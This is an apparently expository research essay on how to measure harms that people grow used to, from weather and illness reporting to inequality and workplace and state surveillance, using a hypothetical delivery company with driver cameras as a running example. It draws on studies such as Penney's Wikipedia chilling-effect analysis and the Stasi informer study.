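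Vignettes fail when people picture the person described differently, or judge her by a different standard than they apply to themselves. The economist Angus Deaton has objected that respondents may differ in their sympathy for her, or fill in missing details from their own lives. This is a serious risk if the vignette describes the harm under study. Drivers who have adapted to cameras will expect the driver in the vignette to adapt too, and will rate her working life higher than they once would have. Researchers would then mistake adaptation for rescaling. A vignette about a hardship unrelated to monitoring, such as late pay or a broken heater, would be safer.

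*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions, whose true answer is the same for everyone. Some are vignettes, and others are visual, such as rating how dark a circle is on a slider from 0 to 100. The paper uses each person's answers to estimate whether she tends to give high or low numbers and how much of the slider she uses.

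Among about 3,350 people recruited online, those who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to give high numbers for their own wellbeing. Correcting for this barely changed the differences in life satisfaction between demographic groups, but it changed several results for anxiety. Correcting for both this tendency and random error reduced the estimated spread of wellbeing in the sample by more than half.

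The visual questions avoid Deaton's objection because respondents don't sympathise with a circle. But they measure only a person's general habits with a slider, which account for roughly three-fifths of the differences in scale use that Benjamin and colleagues found. A driver who has come to expect less from her job may rate circles exactly as she did three years ago. The visual questions are therefore good for comparing the company's depots, or its younger and older drivers, but they could easily miss the kind of rescaling that a long-run harm produces. Vignettes about work are more likely to detect it, but they are subject to the biases Deaton described.

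### Losses that people neither feel nor know about

At their best, these tools accurately measure what a person feels. Suppose the company has been selling a driver's location history for two years without telling her. She felt 7 before the sales began, feels 7 now and remembers feeling 7. A then-test would correctly show no change in her feelings, and vignettes and calibration questions would correctly give no reason to adjust her score.

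The same goes for search results that get worse without anyone noticing, or for someone who can no longer check a contract without a chatbot but has never had to try. A better satisfaction question won't detect any of these losses, so researchers need outside measures, such as a record of who bought the data, a count of wrong search results or a test of checking a contract unaided.

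## Check complaints and fairness judgements against outside counts

Outside measures can also show how far to trust complaints. Researchers have measured weather, illness and income for decades, and have also recorded what people say about them. Comparing the two shows how closely complaints follow actual conditions and how much they depend on other things, such as surprise or access to a doctor.

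### Weather that people stopped mentioning

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) compared temperature records with 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 12.8 million users. These were all the posts with a known location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a word list to pick out the posts about weather, checked 6,000 posts by hand to see how well the list worked, and then counted the weather posts in each county and week.

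The researchers wanted to know whether unusual temperatures drew less comment in places that had already had several years of them. They judged how unusual each week's temperature was by comparing it with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. The posts covered less than three years, which is too short to watch people get used to a warmer March, so the researchers compared counties and seasons whose temperatures had changed differently over the previous 15 years. Their model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

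In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra comment at first, but none where people had already had more than five such years in a row. Comment on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, but that estimate is less precise because the sample was smaller.

From these results, Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline people seemed to be using:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

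Here T is the temperature in a given year, y is the present year, and the weights w add up to 1. People seem to compare today's weather with the weather of two to eight years ago, and the weather of two to four years ago counts most.

Like any baseline that lags behind conditions, this one hides most of a steady trend. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 simulations of a century of high emissions. On average, 26 per cent of years were cooler than people would expect.

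The researchers checked whether people had stopped mentioning the cold because they had bought better coats and no longer suffered from it. They scored the mood of posts that contained no weather words, using two standard tools that count positive and negative language. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts gloomier, and still did after five to ten years of exposure.

The comments faded but the bad mood remained, so the weather had stopped surprising people while still making them feel worse. This is normalisation without adaptation, since adaptation should have made both fade together. Someone who counted only the comments would have concluded that the harm was over in about five years. Rescaling can't easily explain the result, because nobody had asked these people to rate anything.

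The study did not rule out adaptation altogether. It looked back only 15 years, so it could have missed a slower recovery. Restricting the heat sample to humid places also left out hot, dry parts of Texas and Arizona, where many people have air conditioning. Without that restriction, the effect of heat on comments was smaller and much less certain, so people who can buy protection may well adapt.

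Mood also can't show whether a condition has become harmless, because it is still a feeling and so not strictly an outside measure. Even if the bad mood had faded too, the heat might still have been damaging people's sleep or hearts, as night-time noise seems to do. Health records are a better check for such damage. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* (Young, Arthur and Williams, 2025) cites research on suicides and emergency hospital visits that also found no adaptation to rising temperatures.

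The delivery company could similarly compare how often drivers mention the cameras with how they feel during their shifts. It could ask drivers at both depots to rate their mood once a day, in a question that doesn't mention cameras. It shouldn't read their private messages for this comparison, since that would add to the surveillance it is trying to measure.

### Where healthier people report more illness

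Complaints about the weather faded while the weather was still affecting people. Complaints about illness can be even more misleading, because they can be most common where people are healthiest. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) quotes a 2002 editorial in which Sen compared Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had short lives and poor medical facilities, but one of the lowest rates of reported illness. The United States had higher reported rates than Kerala for the same diseases.

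Sen's explanation was that people with schooling and good clinics are better able to recognise an illness as treatable, while others take it for a natural condition. He had pointed out in an earlier lecture that regular use of medical services makes people both healthier and more aware of being ill. A good clinic can therefore reduce illness while increasing reports of it.

Recent figures show a similar pattern. The rates of reported illness below are from Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*, and the life expectancies are from the Reserve Bank of India's *State-wise Life Expectancy* (2025).

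| Place | Reported illness in the past 15 days, 2025 | Life expectancy in years, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 39.7% | 75.1 |
| West Bengal | 24.5% | 72.5 |
| Himachal Pradesh | 15.3% | 74.4 |
| All India | 13.1% | 70.3 |
| Bihar | 9.9% | 69.3 |
| Chhattisgarh | 8.8% | 64.6 |

Ranking these states by reported illness would put Kerala last and Chhattisgarh first, although people in Kerala live more than ten years longer. Infant mortality is also lower in Kerala, at 5 deaths per 1,000 births in 2023 compared with 25 for India as a whole, according to The Wire's *Kerala Has India's Lowest Infant Mortality Rate*.

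However, the relationship is loose. People in Himachal Pradesh live almost as long as people in Kerala but report illness less than half as often. Bihar is also a weaker example than it was when Sen wrote. Its life expectancy was 13.8 years below Kerala's in 1993–97, and the gap is now 5.8 years. Its infant mortality rate, 23 per 1,000 in the Reserve Bank of India's *State-wise Infant Mortality Rate*, is slightly lower than the national figure.

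Kerala also has an older population, and older people are ill more often. In the National Statistics Office's *Survey on Household Social Consumption* (2026), 43.9 per cent of Indians aged 60 or over reported an illness, compared with 22.5 per cent of those aged 45 to 59 and lower rates at younger ages. But age can't explain all of the difference. At these national rates, Kerala's figure would reach 39.7 per cent only if four-fifths of its people were 60 or over, even if everyone else were between 45 and 59.

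Srinivasan and colleagues found that Kerala ranked highest for reported illness in both 1973–74 and 2014. The average length of a reported illness showed the opposite pattern, with Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh having the longest illnesses and Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Punjab among the shortest. People in the poorer states may be reporting only their more serious illnesses, as Sen's account would predict, though poor treatment would also make illnesses last longer.

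Comparisons between individuals seem to contradict Sen. *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) used three national surveys from 1995 to 2004 and found that Indians with no education reported more illness than the most educated. In the 2014 survey, Srinivasan and colleagues found that people educated beyond secondary school had about 40 per cent lower odds of reporting a recent ailment than people with no schooling. If poor people failed to notice their illnesses, one might expect the opposite. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reported health.

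But a group can under-report illness and still report more of it than other groups do. Suppose 40 per cent of uneducated people are ill and half of them say so in a survey, while 15 per cent of educated people are ill and all of them say so. The reported rates are then 20 and 15 per cent. They correctly show which group is sicker, but the reported gap is 5 percentage points when the true gap is 25.

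Medical tests can measure the under-reporting directly. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. So self-reports may be good enough to show which of two groups in the same place is worse off, but they are much less reliable for estimating the size of a harm or for comparing places where people have different chances of finding out that something is wrong.

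Changes over time raise the same difficulty. Between 2017–18 and 2025, the share of Indians who reported a recent illness rose from 7.5 to 13.1 per cent. The National Statistics Office attributes the rise to earlier detection in its headline, but chronic disease may also have become more common. Life expectancy rose slightly over roughly the same period, which makes it hard to believe that illness rose by three-quarters but doesn't rule out a smaller increase.

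An employer that explains clearly what its AI system records, and opens a helpful complaints desk, should expect complaints to rise. A regulator that ranked employers by number of complaints would penalise this employer and reward one that didn't tell its workers what was recorded.

### Getting used to wider gaps in income

Fairness judgements can also depend on what people are used to. If people judge a pay gap by the gaps around them, a country could become steadily more unequal without its citizens rating it as less fair.

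Kris-Stella Trump tested this idea with four experiments in *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences* (2017). In three of them, people's own experience of inequality, or information about inequality in their country, changed which income differences they considered legitimate. In the fourth, she found that one cause was the wish to see existing arrangements as just, which psychologists call system justification.

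*The paradox of inequality* (Mijs, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers told some Swedes and Americans how unequal incomes in their country were. The people who were told then favoured a ratio of high to low incomes up to 50 per cent larger than people who were not told.

Someone can come to accept more inequality and still grow more dissatisfied with it. Suppose a woman believes that bosses earn 20 times as much as cleaners, and thinks 10 times would be fair. She then learns that they earn 40 times as much, and now says 15 times would be fair. Her ideal ratio has risen by half, but the actual ratio is 2.7 times her new ideal, whereas before she thought it was twice her ideal.

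Experiments like these don't show what happens over a lifetime. *Experienced Inequality and Preferences for Redistribution* (Roth and Wohlfart, 2018) used large national surveys to compare people who had lived through different levels of inequality. Those who had experienced more inequality were less likely to favour redistribution or to consider the present distribution unfair, even after the researchers controlled for income and current economic conditions. A shifting baseline would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between people who grew up at different times.

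Mijs pooled answers given by 49,383 people in 23 countries between 1987 and 2012 and found no statistical relationship between how unequal a country was and how concerned its citizens were about inequality. People in more unequal countries were more likely to attribute success to hard work, and people who believed this were much less concerned about inequality.

Most of this pattern came from differences between countries, so it may reflect history or culture rather than adaptation. The United States, for example, could have unusually high inequality and an unusually strong belief in self-made success for separate reasons. Mijs also compared present inequality with the level when each person reached adulthood, and found that people who had lived through rising inequality believed more strongly in meritocracy.

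A later study, Ehmes and Gangl's *The paradox of inequality that isn't* (2026), contradicts this. It used three decades of surveys from 39 rich democracies and found no sign that inequality strengthens belief in meritocracy. That belief declined when the gap between rich and poor widened.

In Goethe University Frankfurt's *Social Inequality Harms the Foundations of Society* (2026), Gangl says the studies disagree because their methods differ. Mijs took people's own social mobility into account, while Ehmes and Gangl considered only their current status. Gangl therefore thinks Mijs measured how people who move up or down in more and less equal societies explain success, rather than how citizens typically respond when inequality rises. Gangl is defending his own study, but it covers more countries and fits the question about rising inequality better.

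Other work by the Frankfurt group suggests that people do notice rising inequality. As it rises, almost every social group except the upper middle class perceives more conflict in society. People in more unequal countries are also more likely to feel that politicians don't listen to them. People who feel ignored may stop protesting about a gap they still consider unjust.

So it isn't clear whether people come to accept rising inequality, but statisticians can measure inequality without settling that question. They calculate the top tenth's share of income from tax records and household surveys, so a rise would show up even if people had come to accept it. Mijs cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which the top tenth of households took home 25 per cent of earnings and owned more than half of all wealth.

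Income share estimates contain errors because rich people can hide income and tax rules change. They also don't measure whether those 5 points are unjust, which depends on the standard of harm a researcher has chosen. Fairness ratings can't replace a measure of the gap, but they are worth collecting because they show what people will accept.

### When a problem shrinks and the category widens

So far, complaints have mostly understated the harm. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found that judgements can also err in the other direction. They showed people a long series of dots, ranging in colour from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some people, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6 per cent during the series, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

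Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't stop this, and neither did offering them money to stay consistent. The researchers found the same pattern in more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw threats in faces they had previously considered harmless, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would have accepted earlier.

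If people judge AI systems in the same way, complaints could stay level while the systems improve. Suppose a chatbot maker eliminates nearly all dangerous medical advice. Its reviewers might start to flag answers that are only vague and report as many unsafe answers as before.

The effect also worked in reverse. When blue dots became more common, people became stricter about what counted as blue. As a harm spreads, people may therefore stop counting its milder forms, and complaints would then understate its growth.

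These were short laboratory tasks, so they don't show how much categories shift over years of real work. A wider category can also be an improvement. A hospital that has eliminated fatal drug errors is right to start investigating minor ones, but it shouldn't compare this year's count of "errors" with a count from before the definition changed.

Researchers can check for this by having the same people grade old and new cases together. Suppose a privacy officer at the delivery company classed 40 of the 200 complaints in the first year as serious, and 32 of the 80 in the third. By the officer's grading, the serious share doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. The company then removes the dates, shuffles all 280 complaints and has two people grade them by a written rule. If they class 80 of the first-year complaints and 32 of the third-year ones as serious, the share was 40 per cent in both years,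 and the apparent rise came from a change in the officer's standard.

### Incident databases, complaints and lawsuits about AI

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems, largely from the news, and the OECD runs a similar monitor that draws on news articles. Both help developers see how systems have failed before, but they are less useful for showing whether harm is growing, because they depend on what journalists consider worth reporting.

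In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. News outlets around the world covered the story. Courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings, most of which received far less attention. News outlets can stop covering a repeated harm, just as Twitter users stopped mentioning repeated cold. Mijs cites research showing that coverage of inequality in American newspapers and magazines between 1980 and 2010 did not follow actual inequality at all. A rise in a news-based count is equally hard to interpret, because it could come from wider use of AI or greater interest in it.

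Consumer complaints depend on what consumers know rather than on journalists. To complain about an AI system, people have to realise that something has gone wrong, suspect that AI was involved and find somewhere to send the complaint. A tenant whose application fails because of a screening score may never learn that the score exists and so, like Sen's patients in Bihar, be unable to recognise her problem.

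Lawsuits leave better records because courts examine evidence, but a lawsuit requires an injury that the law recognises. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's name-matching software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a US government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses could seek damages over the false flags. A researcher who counted only successful claims would miss the other 6,332, more than three-quarters of those wrongly flagged. The number of lawsuits can also change because a law changes, even if the software works as before.

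Governments have started to require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Because reporting is mandatory, counts of these incidents should depend less on whether anyone is still surprised or annoyed by them.

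But these laws are for emergencies. SB 53's incidents include death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot left ten million people slightly worse at checking a contract, there would be no single incident to report, so the 15-day deadline would never start.

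A year without any reports under these laws would be reassuring about catastrophes, provided developers had looked for them and reported honestly. It would not show whether slow losses had occurred. Someone has to take the same measurements every year to detect those, whether or not anything seems to have happened.

### How to read a fall in complaints

Before treating a fall in complaints as good news, a researcher should check what else could have caused it.

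| Check | What to find out | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many people the system affected, and for how long | Fewer people used it or worked under it |
| Ease of complaining | How long a complaint takes, who can see it and whether people know where to send it | Complaints about unrelated problems fell too |
| Expected response | What happened after earlier complaints | Complaints stopped leading to any change |
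| Grading | Whether today's reviewers would class old complaints in the same way | The definition or the reviewers changed |
| Outside count | How often the condition itself occurred | It stayed level or rose while complaints fell |

Complaints to the delivery company about cameras fell from 200 in the first year to 80 in the third. Suppose the company finds that drivers spent 20 per cent fewer hours under the cameras in the third year than in the first. If nothing else had changed, it should have received 160 complaints in the third year.

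The company also replaced its paper form with an app in the second year. To check whether the app discourages complaints, it compares complaints about broken heaters with the workshop's own count. The workshop recorded 50 broken heaters in each year, but complaints about them fell from 40 to 20. If the app discouraged complaints about cameras to the same extent, the expected number falls from 160 to 80, which is the number the company received. Fewer hours and the switch to the app seem to explain the entire fall, and there is no sign that drivers mind the cameras less or have given up complaining.

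That conclusion assumes that managers used the cameras as much as before in each hour of driving. But they used them more. According to the access log, managers opened footage 1,000 times in the first year and 1,600 times in the third. In the first year, there was one complaint for every five openings. At that rate, 1,600 openings would have produced 320 complaints, or 160 after allowing for the app. The company received 80, half as many as it should have expected.

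The log can't show why complaints fell. Drivers may have stopped minding, or they may have decided that complaining is useless, which is more likely if earlier complaints changed nothing. They may also not know how often managers view the footage. The company can test the last possibility by telling a random half of its drivers how often managers have viewed their footage. If those drivers complain more than the others, at least some drivers had been quiet because they didn't know.

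## Measure surveillance by what people stop doing

The delivery company could also ask its drivers how much they worry about being watched. Pollsters have asked the public similar questions for decades, and most people say they are concerned. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much phone and internet traffic the agency collected. A year later, 80 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that people should be concerned about government surveillance. But in another Pew survey, only a quarter of respondents who knew about the surveillance said they had changed how they used technology. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, cites both results.

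Researchers call this mismatch between stated concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. Some conclude that people exaggerate their concern to pollsters. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, attributes the mismatch to uncertainty instead. A woman who gives a shop her address can't know who will hold it in ten years or how they will use it. She may mind those later uses a great deal, so handing over the address doesn't show that she is indifferent to them.

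Survey questions also go out of date. *How Internet Users' Privacy Concerns Have Evolved Since 2002* (Antón, Earp and Young, 2009) had a proper baseline, because the researchers reran their own 2002 survey in 2008. In 2002, people worried most about companies passing on their information, storing it and failing to tell them about it. Those concerns don't clearly cover a driver's objection to having software guess how tired she is.

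### Ten homes under cameras

In the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put video cameras and microphones in ten Finnish homes and logged what the residents did on their computers, phones and televisions. Twelve people filled in monthly stress questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months. According to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), the system caused all but one of them annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger, but their stress scores didn't rise correspondingly. They also changed their behaviour to hide things from the system. The researchers concluded that people can gradually get used to surveillance even while they oppose it.

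A researcher with only the stress scores would have missed most of this. But the study had only twelve participants and no comparison group. Petri Myllymäki, one of the researchers, warned in *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* that the sample might be biased, because everyone in it had answered an internet advertisement. People who couldn't bear a camera in the kitchen were unlikely to reply, so the study probably understates how much an average household would mind.

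Outside an experiment, people may also give up objecting. Draper and Turow argue that companies' routine practices encourage this resignation, so an organisation that measures concern may also be helping to suppress it. The delivery company should therefore ask drivers separately whether they want more control over what the cameras record and whether they think they could get it. Suppose 70 per cent want more control in both the first year and the third, but the share who think they could get it falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Complaints would probably fall too, even though just as many drivers want more control.

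People may also judge privacy by how it has changed rather than by how much they have. Suppose two drivers' companies both keep footage for 30 days, but one used to keep it for 7 days and the other for 90. The first driver has lost privacy and the second has gained it, though they now have the same amount. *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* (Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti, 2018) found experimentally that the level of risk and the change in it can each affect people's decisions. In real choices, the level mattered less than it did in hypothetical ones, and the change mattered more.

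If that is right, a survey that asks drivers what they would accept will overstate how much attention they pay to the level of surveillance. A company could also lengthen storage from 7 days to 90 in small steps, with little resistance at any step. However, when other researchers repeated the work in three experiments, neither the level nor the change affected what people actually chose. The idea fits what psychologists know about baselines, but there is only weak evidence that people make real privacy decisions this way.

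### When refusals rise

*Shifts in Privacy Concerns* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2012) examined more than three million responses to an online marketing survey and found that people refused to state their income increasingly often between 2001 and 2008. If they had simply got used to losing privacy, they should have become more willing to give information away. The study tracked a single question because the opportunities to reveal information had multiplied, which makes overall disclosure hard to interpret.

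They attribute the trend partly to people seeing privacy as relevant in more situations than before. Older people refused more often than younger people, and the gap widened. The gap could come from a baseline that shifts between generations or from age itself, since older people may have more money and more reason not to disclose it.

Evidence from Dallman and Totty (2025) makes it less likely that refusals rose only because people were tired of surveys. They studied refusals in the Current Population Survey, a large US government household survey, as broadband reached different counties at different times. Refusals rose immediately after broadband arrived, and its spread can explain nearly all of the increase from 1995 to 2008. Among households that did take part, people became more likely to skip questions on more private topics. Tiredness alone wouldn't explain why refusals rose when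 broadband arrived or why people skipped those questions in particular.

The two studies show that exposure to a new risk can make people more protective for more than a decade. But both end in 2008, when home internet use was still fairly new. Discontent would also grow at first under a lagging baseline, so the results don't rule out later adaptation.

Refusals can also distort surveys that measure concern. Suppose 40 per cent of drivers strongly object to the cameras. At first, one in ten drivers ignores the company's survey, among objectors and non-objectors alike. Later, 40 per cent of the objectors ignore it, while the response rate among other drivers stays the same. The share of respondents who object falls from 40 to 31 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

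### Privacy, fishing and the law

*How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, starts with Microsoft catching state-backed hackers who were using its AI tools. Some people inferred that Microsoft was spying on its users. Others replied that cloud companies obviously monitor their customers, so calling this spying was unfair. The essay treats that reply as a shifted baseline, like those of Pauly's fisheries scientists. Software once ran on a person's own computer without reporting back to anyone, but each generation of users takes the privacy of its youth as normal.

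The comparison explains how a large loss can pass unnoticed, but it needs two qualifications. First, people can predict that they will be watched and still think it wrong, and those who refused to state their incomes may have done both. Second, the essay recommends working out what a healthy technological ecosystem would look like, as fisheries scientists now do for the sea, and this is harder for privacy than for fish. Biologists can estimate how many cod a fleet may take without shrinking the stock, but nobody has a similar calculation for privacy, so somebody has to choose a standard and defend it.

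In American law, whether the police need a warrant can depend on whether a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy", meaning one that she actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that this standard lets surveillance weaken the rules that are supposed to limit it. They distinguish "chops", which carry a significant and immediate risk of harm, from "nicks", which seem tolerable one at a time. The law tends to address only the chops. People get used to the nicks and expect less privacy, so the next intrusion looks reasonable.

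The delivery company's yearly additions to its cameras are examples of nicks. Hartzog and colleagues give three reasons why the law would miss them. The law assesses harm at a particular moment, and no single addition does much. It also treats consent as an excuse, so a driver who signs a form in January has waived her objection. Finally, it considers only the harm that follows closely from each act, so nobody has to answer for the combined effect of the additions.

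The courts have some protection against this. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a hypothetical in which the government announced on national television that it would search homes without warrants. People might stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said judges should then ask what people ought to be able to expect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it extended protection to phone location records, although most people knew that phones reveal where they are. The law professor Orin Kerr sees such rulings as courts restoring an earlier balance. Hartzog and colleagues think present law cannot restore it. *Carpenter* suggests they overstate the point, but judges are not obliged to resist a shifting baseline every time.

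This makes a count of legal violations unreliable over long periods. If a company breaks the rules 20 times in 2026 and 10 times in 2036, its conduct may have improved, or the rules may now permit half of what they used to punish it for. Researchers should judge both years by the 2026 rules as well as the 2036 rules. Hartzog and colleagues would prefer lawmakers to regulate the design of technologies and ban some practices outright. A ban also makes measurement easier, because it doesn't loosen by itself when people stop objecting.

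### Norms can change for good reasons

In *Normalizing Surveillance*, Selinger (2021) infers from results in moral psychology that widespread surveillance will typically make people favour it. A sceptic could accept this and ask what is wrong with it, since people may have learned that a technology is useful or that the dangers they feared never came. Some older privacy norms also deserved to disappear. In 1868 the Supreme Court of North Carolina declined to punish a man who had whipped his wife, partly because it didn't want to expose family life to public view. A researcher who used the privacy of the 1860s as her baseline would count later laws against domestic violence as a loss.

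*Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* makes a similar objection to judges who treat a social norm as permanently settled. Old norms often discriminate by race, gender or class, and a court that treats them as fixed writes that discrimination into law. The article also criticises courts that wait for new norms to become clear before ruling on new surveillance, because waiting gives others the power to shape those norms.

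Behaviour can help show whether people have really accepted surveillance. A driver who has accepted the cameras for good reasons shouldn't need to work around them. If she tells a survey she doesn't mind them but walks to the far end of the car park to ring her union, her answer is incomplete.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of the authorities deters people from doing something lawful. Penney looked for one among readers of the English Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a US government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and collected their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The 415 people he surveyed online rated the topics as moderately sensitive, and were more likely to say they would avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring online activity.

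His model fits one straight line to the months before the disclosures of June 2013 and another to the months after:

views(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂A + β₃M + error

Here t is the month, A equals 1 after the disclosures and 0 before, and M is the number of months since the disclosures. β₁ is the trend before June, β₂ is the immediate jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had caused huge surges in its readership. Views of the other 47 articles dropped immediately by about 24 per cent, and a monthly rise of 41,421 views turned into a monthly fall of 26,092.

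Articles that shouldn't worry anyone provide a comparison.

| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −24% |
| The 30 most sensitive of these | −26% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19%, not statistically significant |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2%, not statistically significant |
| All articles | −15% |

Views of Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent, so Penney attributes a further drop of about 10 points to the disclosures. The estimate depends a good deal on which articles are used for comparison. The 30 most sensitive articles lost 24 points more than those on infrastructure, but only 7 points more than those on domestic security. When Penney corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the gap with the security articles widened to 18 points.

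The main challenge to Penney's work came in court, after the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used the work as evidence. The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to criticise it. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that views of the sensitive articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, so Snowden's disclosures in June can't have started the decline. The Boston Marathon bombing in April had probably sent readers to articles about explosives, and a model with a single break in June would make their fading interest look like an effect of the disclosures.

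The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) had noted that Penney's counts also left out people reading on phones. Salzberg estimates that mobile readers' share of all views rose from about 12 to 32 per cent during the study. If total views had stayed the same, this shift alone would have cut desktop views by 23 per cent. But the shift was gradual, so it can't easily explain a sudden drop, and it should have affected the comparison articles too. Salzberg replies that traffic to those articles followed a different pattern even before June, which makes them poor controls.

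The objection about April seems the most damaging. Some chilling effect remains plausible, because an MIT study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures. But its size on Wikipedia is uncertain, and the evidence that it lasted is poor. Salzberg found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier levels, even after he made a rough allowance for phones. Readers may still have been afraid, since terrorist attacks in those years gave them more reason to read about terrorism. Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and privacy software found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly".

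So avoidance can fade too, perhaps because people have stopped caring, decided that avoidance was pointless, or forgotten about the surveillance. Avoidance also requires people to know that someone is watching, so a company that monitors its workers secretly will see none. The NSA was collecting data before June 2013, but readers had no particular reason to change their habits until a newspaper reported it.

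### Counties with more informers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on a huge network of informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines what happened after reunification in counties where that network had been denser. Simply comparing counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. The study therefore compares places close to each other on either side of an administrative border, where people had much in common but lived under different Stasi offices. It combines this comparison with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that here uses only the differences in spying that arose from how the Stasi was administered, rather than from how rebellious the residents were.

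More spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions. In the 2019 version of their paper, Lichter and colleagues also report substantial and lasting economic damage, with lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. In a 2016 version, they found less social activity and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

The Stasi study is unusually useful for measuring a harm that people have got used to, because it didn't need anyone to remember life before the Stasi or to blame it for anything. Rescaling could affect the study's measure of trust, which is self-reported, but not its measures of income and employment. The damage also continued for years after the surveillance ended, and a study that stopped in 1990 would have missed that later damage.

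The design depends on places on either side of the border differing in spying and little else. If the districts also ran their factories or schools differently, some of the damage may be due to those policies. Migration complicates the results too. Suppose half of a county's 100 residents are trusting, and 20 of those leave. Trust falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, which is a real loss to the county, although nobody has become more suspicious. Lichter and colleagues maintain that surveillance, not some other mechanism, explains their results.

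Applying the results directly to AI would be rash, because Stasi informers were often colleagues and friends, and many people learned who had betrayed them when the files opened in 1992. A camera in a van may do less damage to drivers' trust in each other, since none of them is secretly operating it, but it might do more damage to their trust in managers. The company could ask drivers about both kinds of trust and compare their answers with those from the camera-free depot.

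### Face recognition and monitoring at work

Recent figures on AI surveillance mostly show how widely organisations use it and how often it makes mistakes. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025, its live face recognition scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces scanned, or one per 208 alerts. The second rate matters more to someone an officer has stopped. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but the disparity is a good reason to keep recording the race of people wrongly flagged.

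These counts don't depend on whether Londoners have got used to the cameras. But false alerts are only one kind of harm. If the software became perfect, they would fall to zero whether the police scanned 3 million faces or 30 million. Anyone who objects to the scanning itself also needs to track the number of faces scanned.

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90 per cent of the American managers said their firms used at least one kind of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79 per cent across four European countries, and 40 per cent in Japan. Some of this software is much simpler than AI, and a firm that uses one scheduling program counts the same as a firm that scores every keystroke. The survey is still a useful record of exposure at a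 known date. The results also suggest that American researchers who want an unmonitored comparison group should recruit one soon.

### Which measures would still register the harm

The table ranks six measures by how well they would register harm from surveillance once people had got used to it. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Rank | Measure | After people get used to surveillance | Main weakness |
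|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capacity: what the system can record, combine, keep and act on | Unaffected | Shows exposure, which may or may not do harm |
| 2 | Errors, from an independent audit | Unaffected | Misses any harm that an accurate system does |
| 3 | Avoidance of lawful activities | May last as a habit, but can fade | Absent when people don't know about the surveillance |
| 4 | Self-censorship in speech and writing | Much like avoidance | Hard to observe, so researchers often have to ask |
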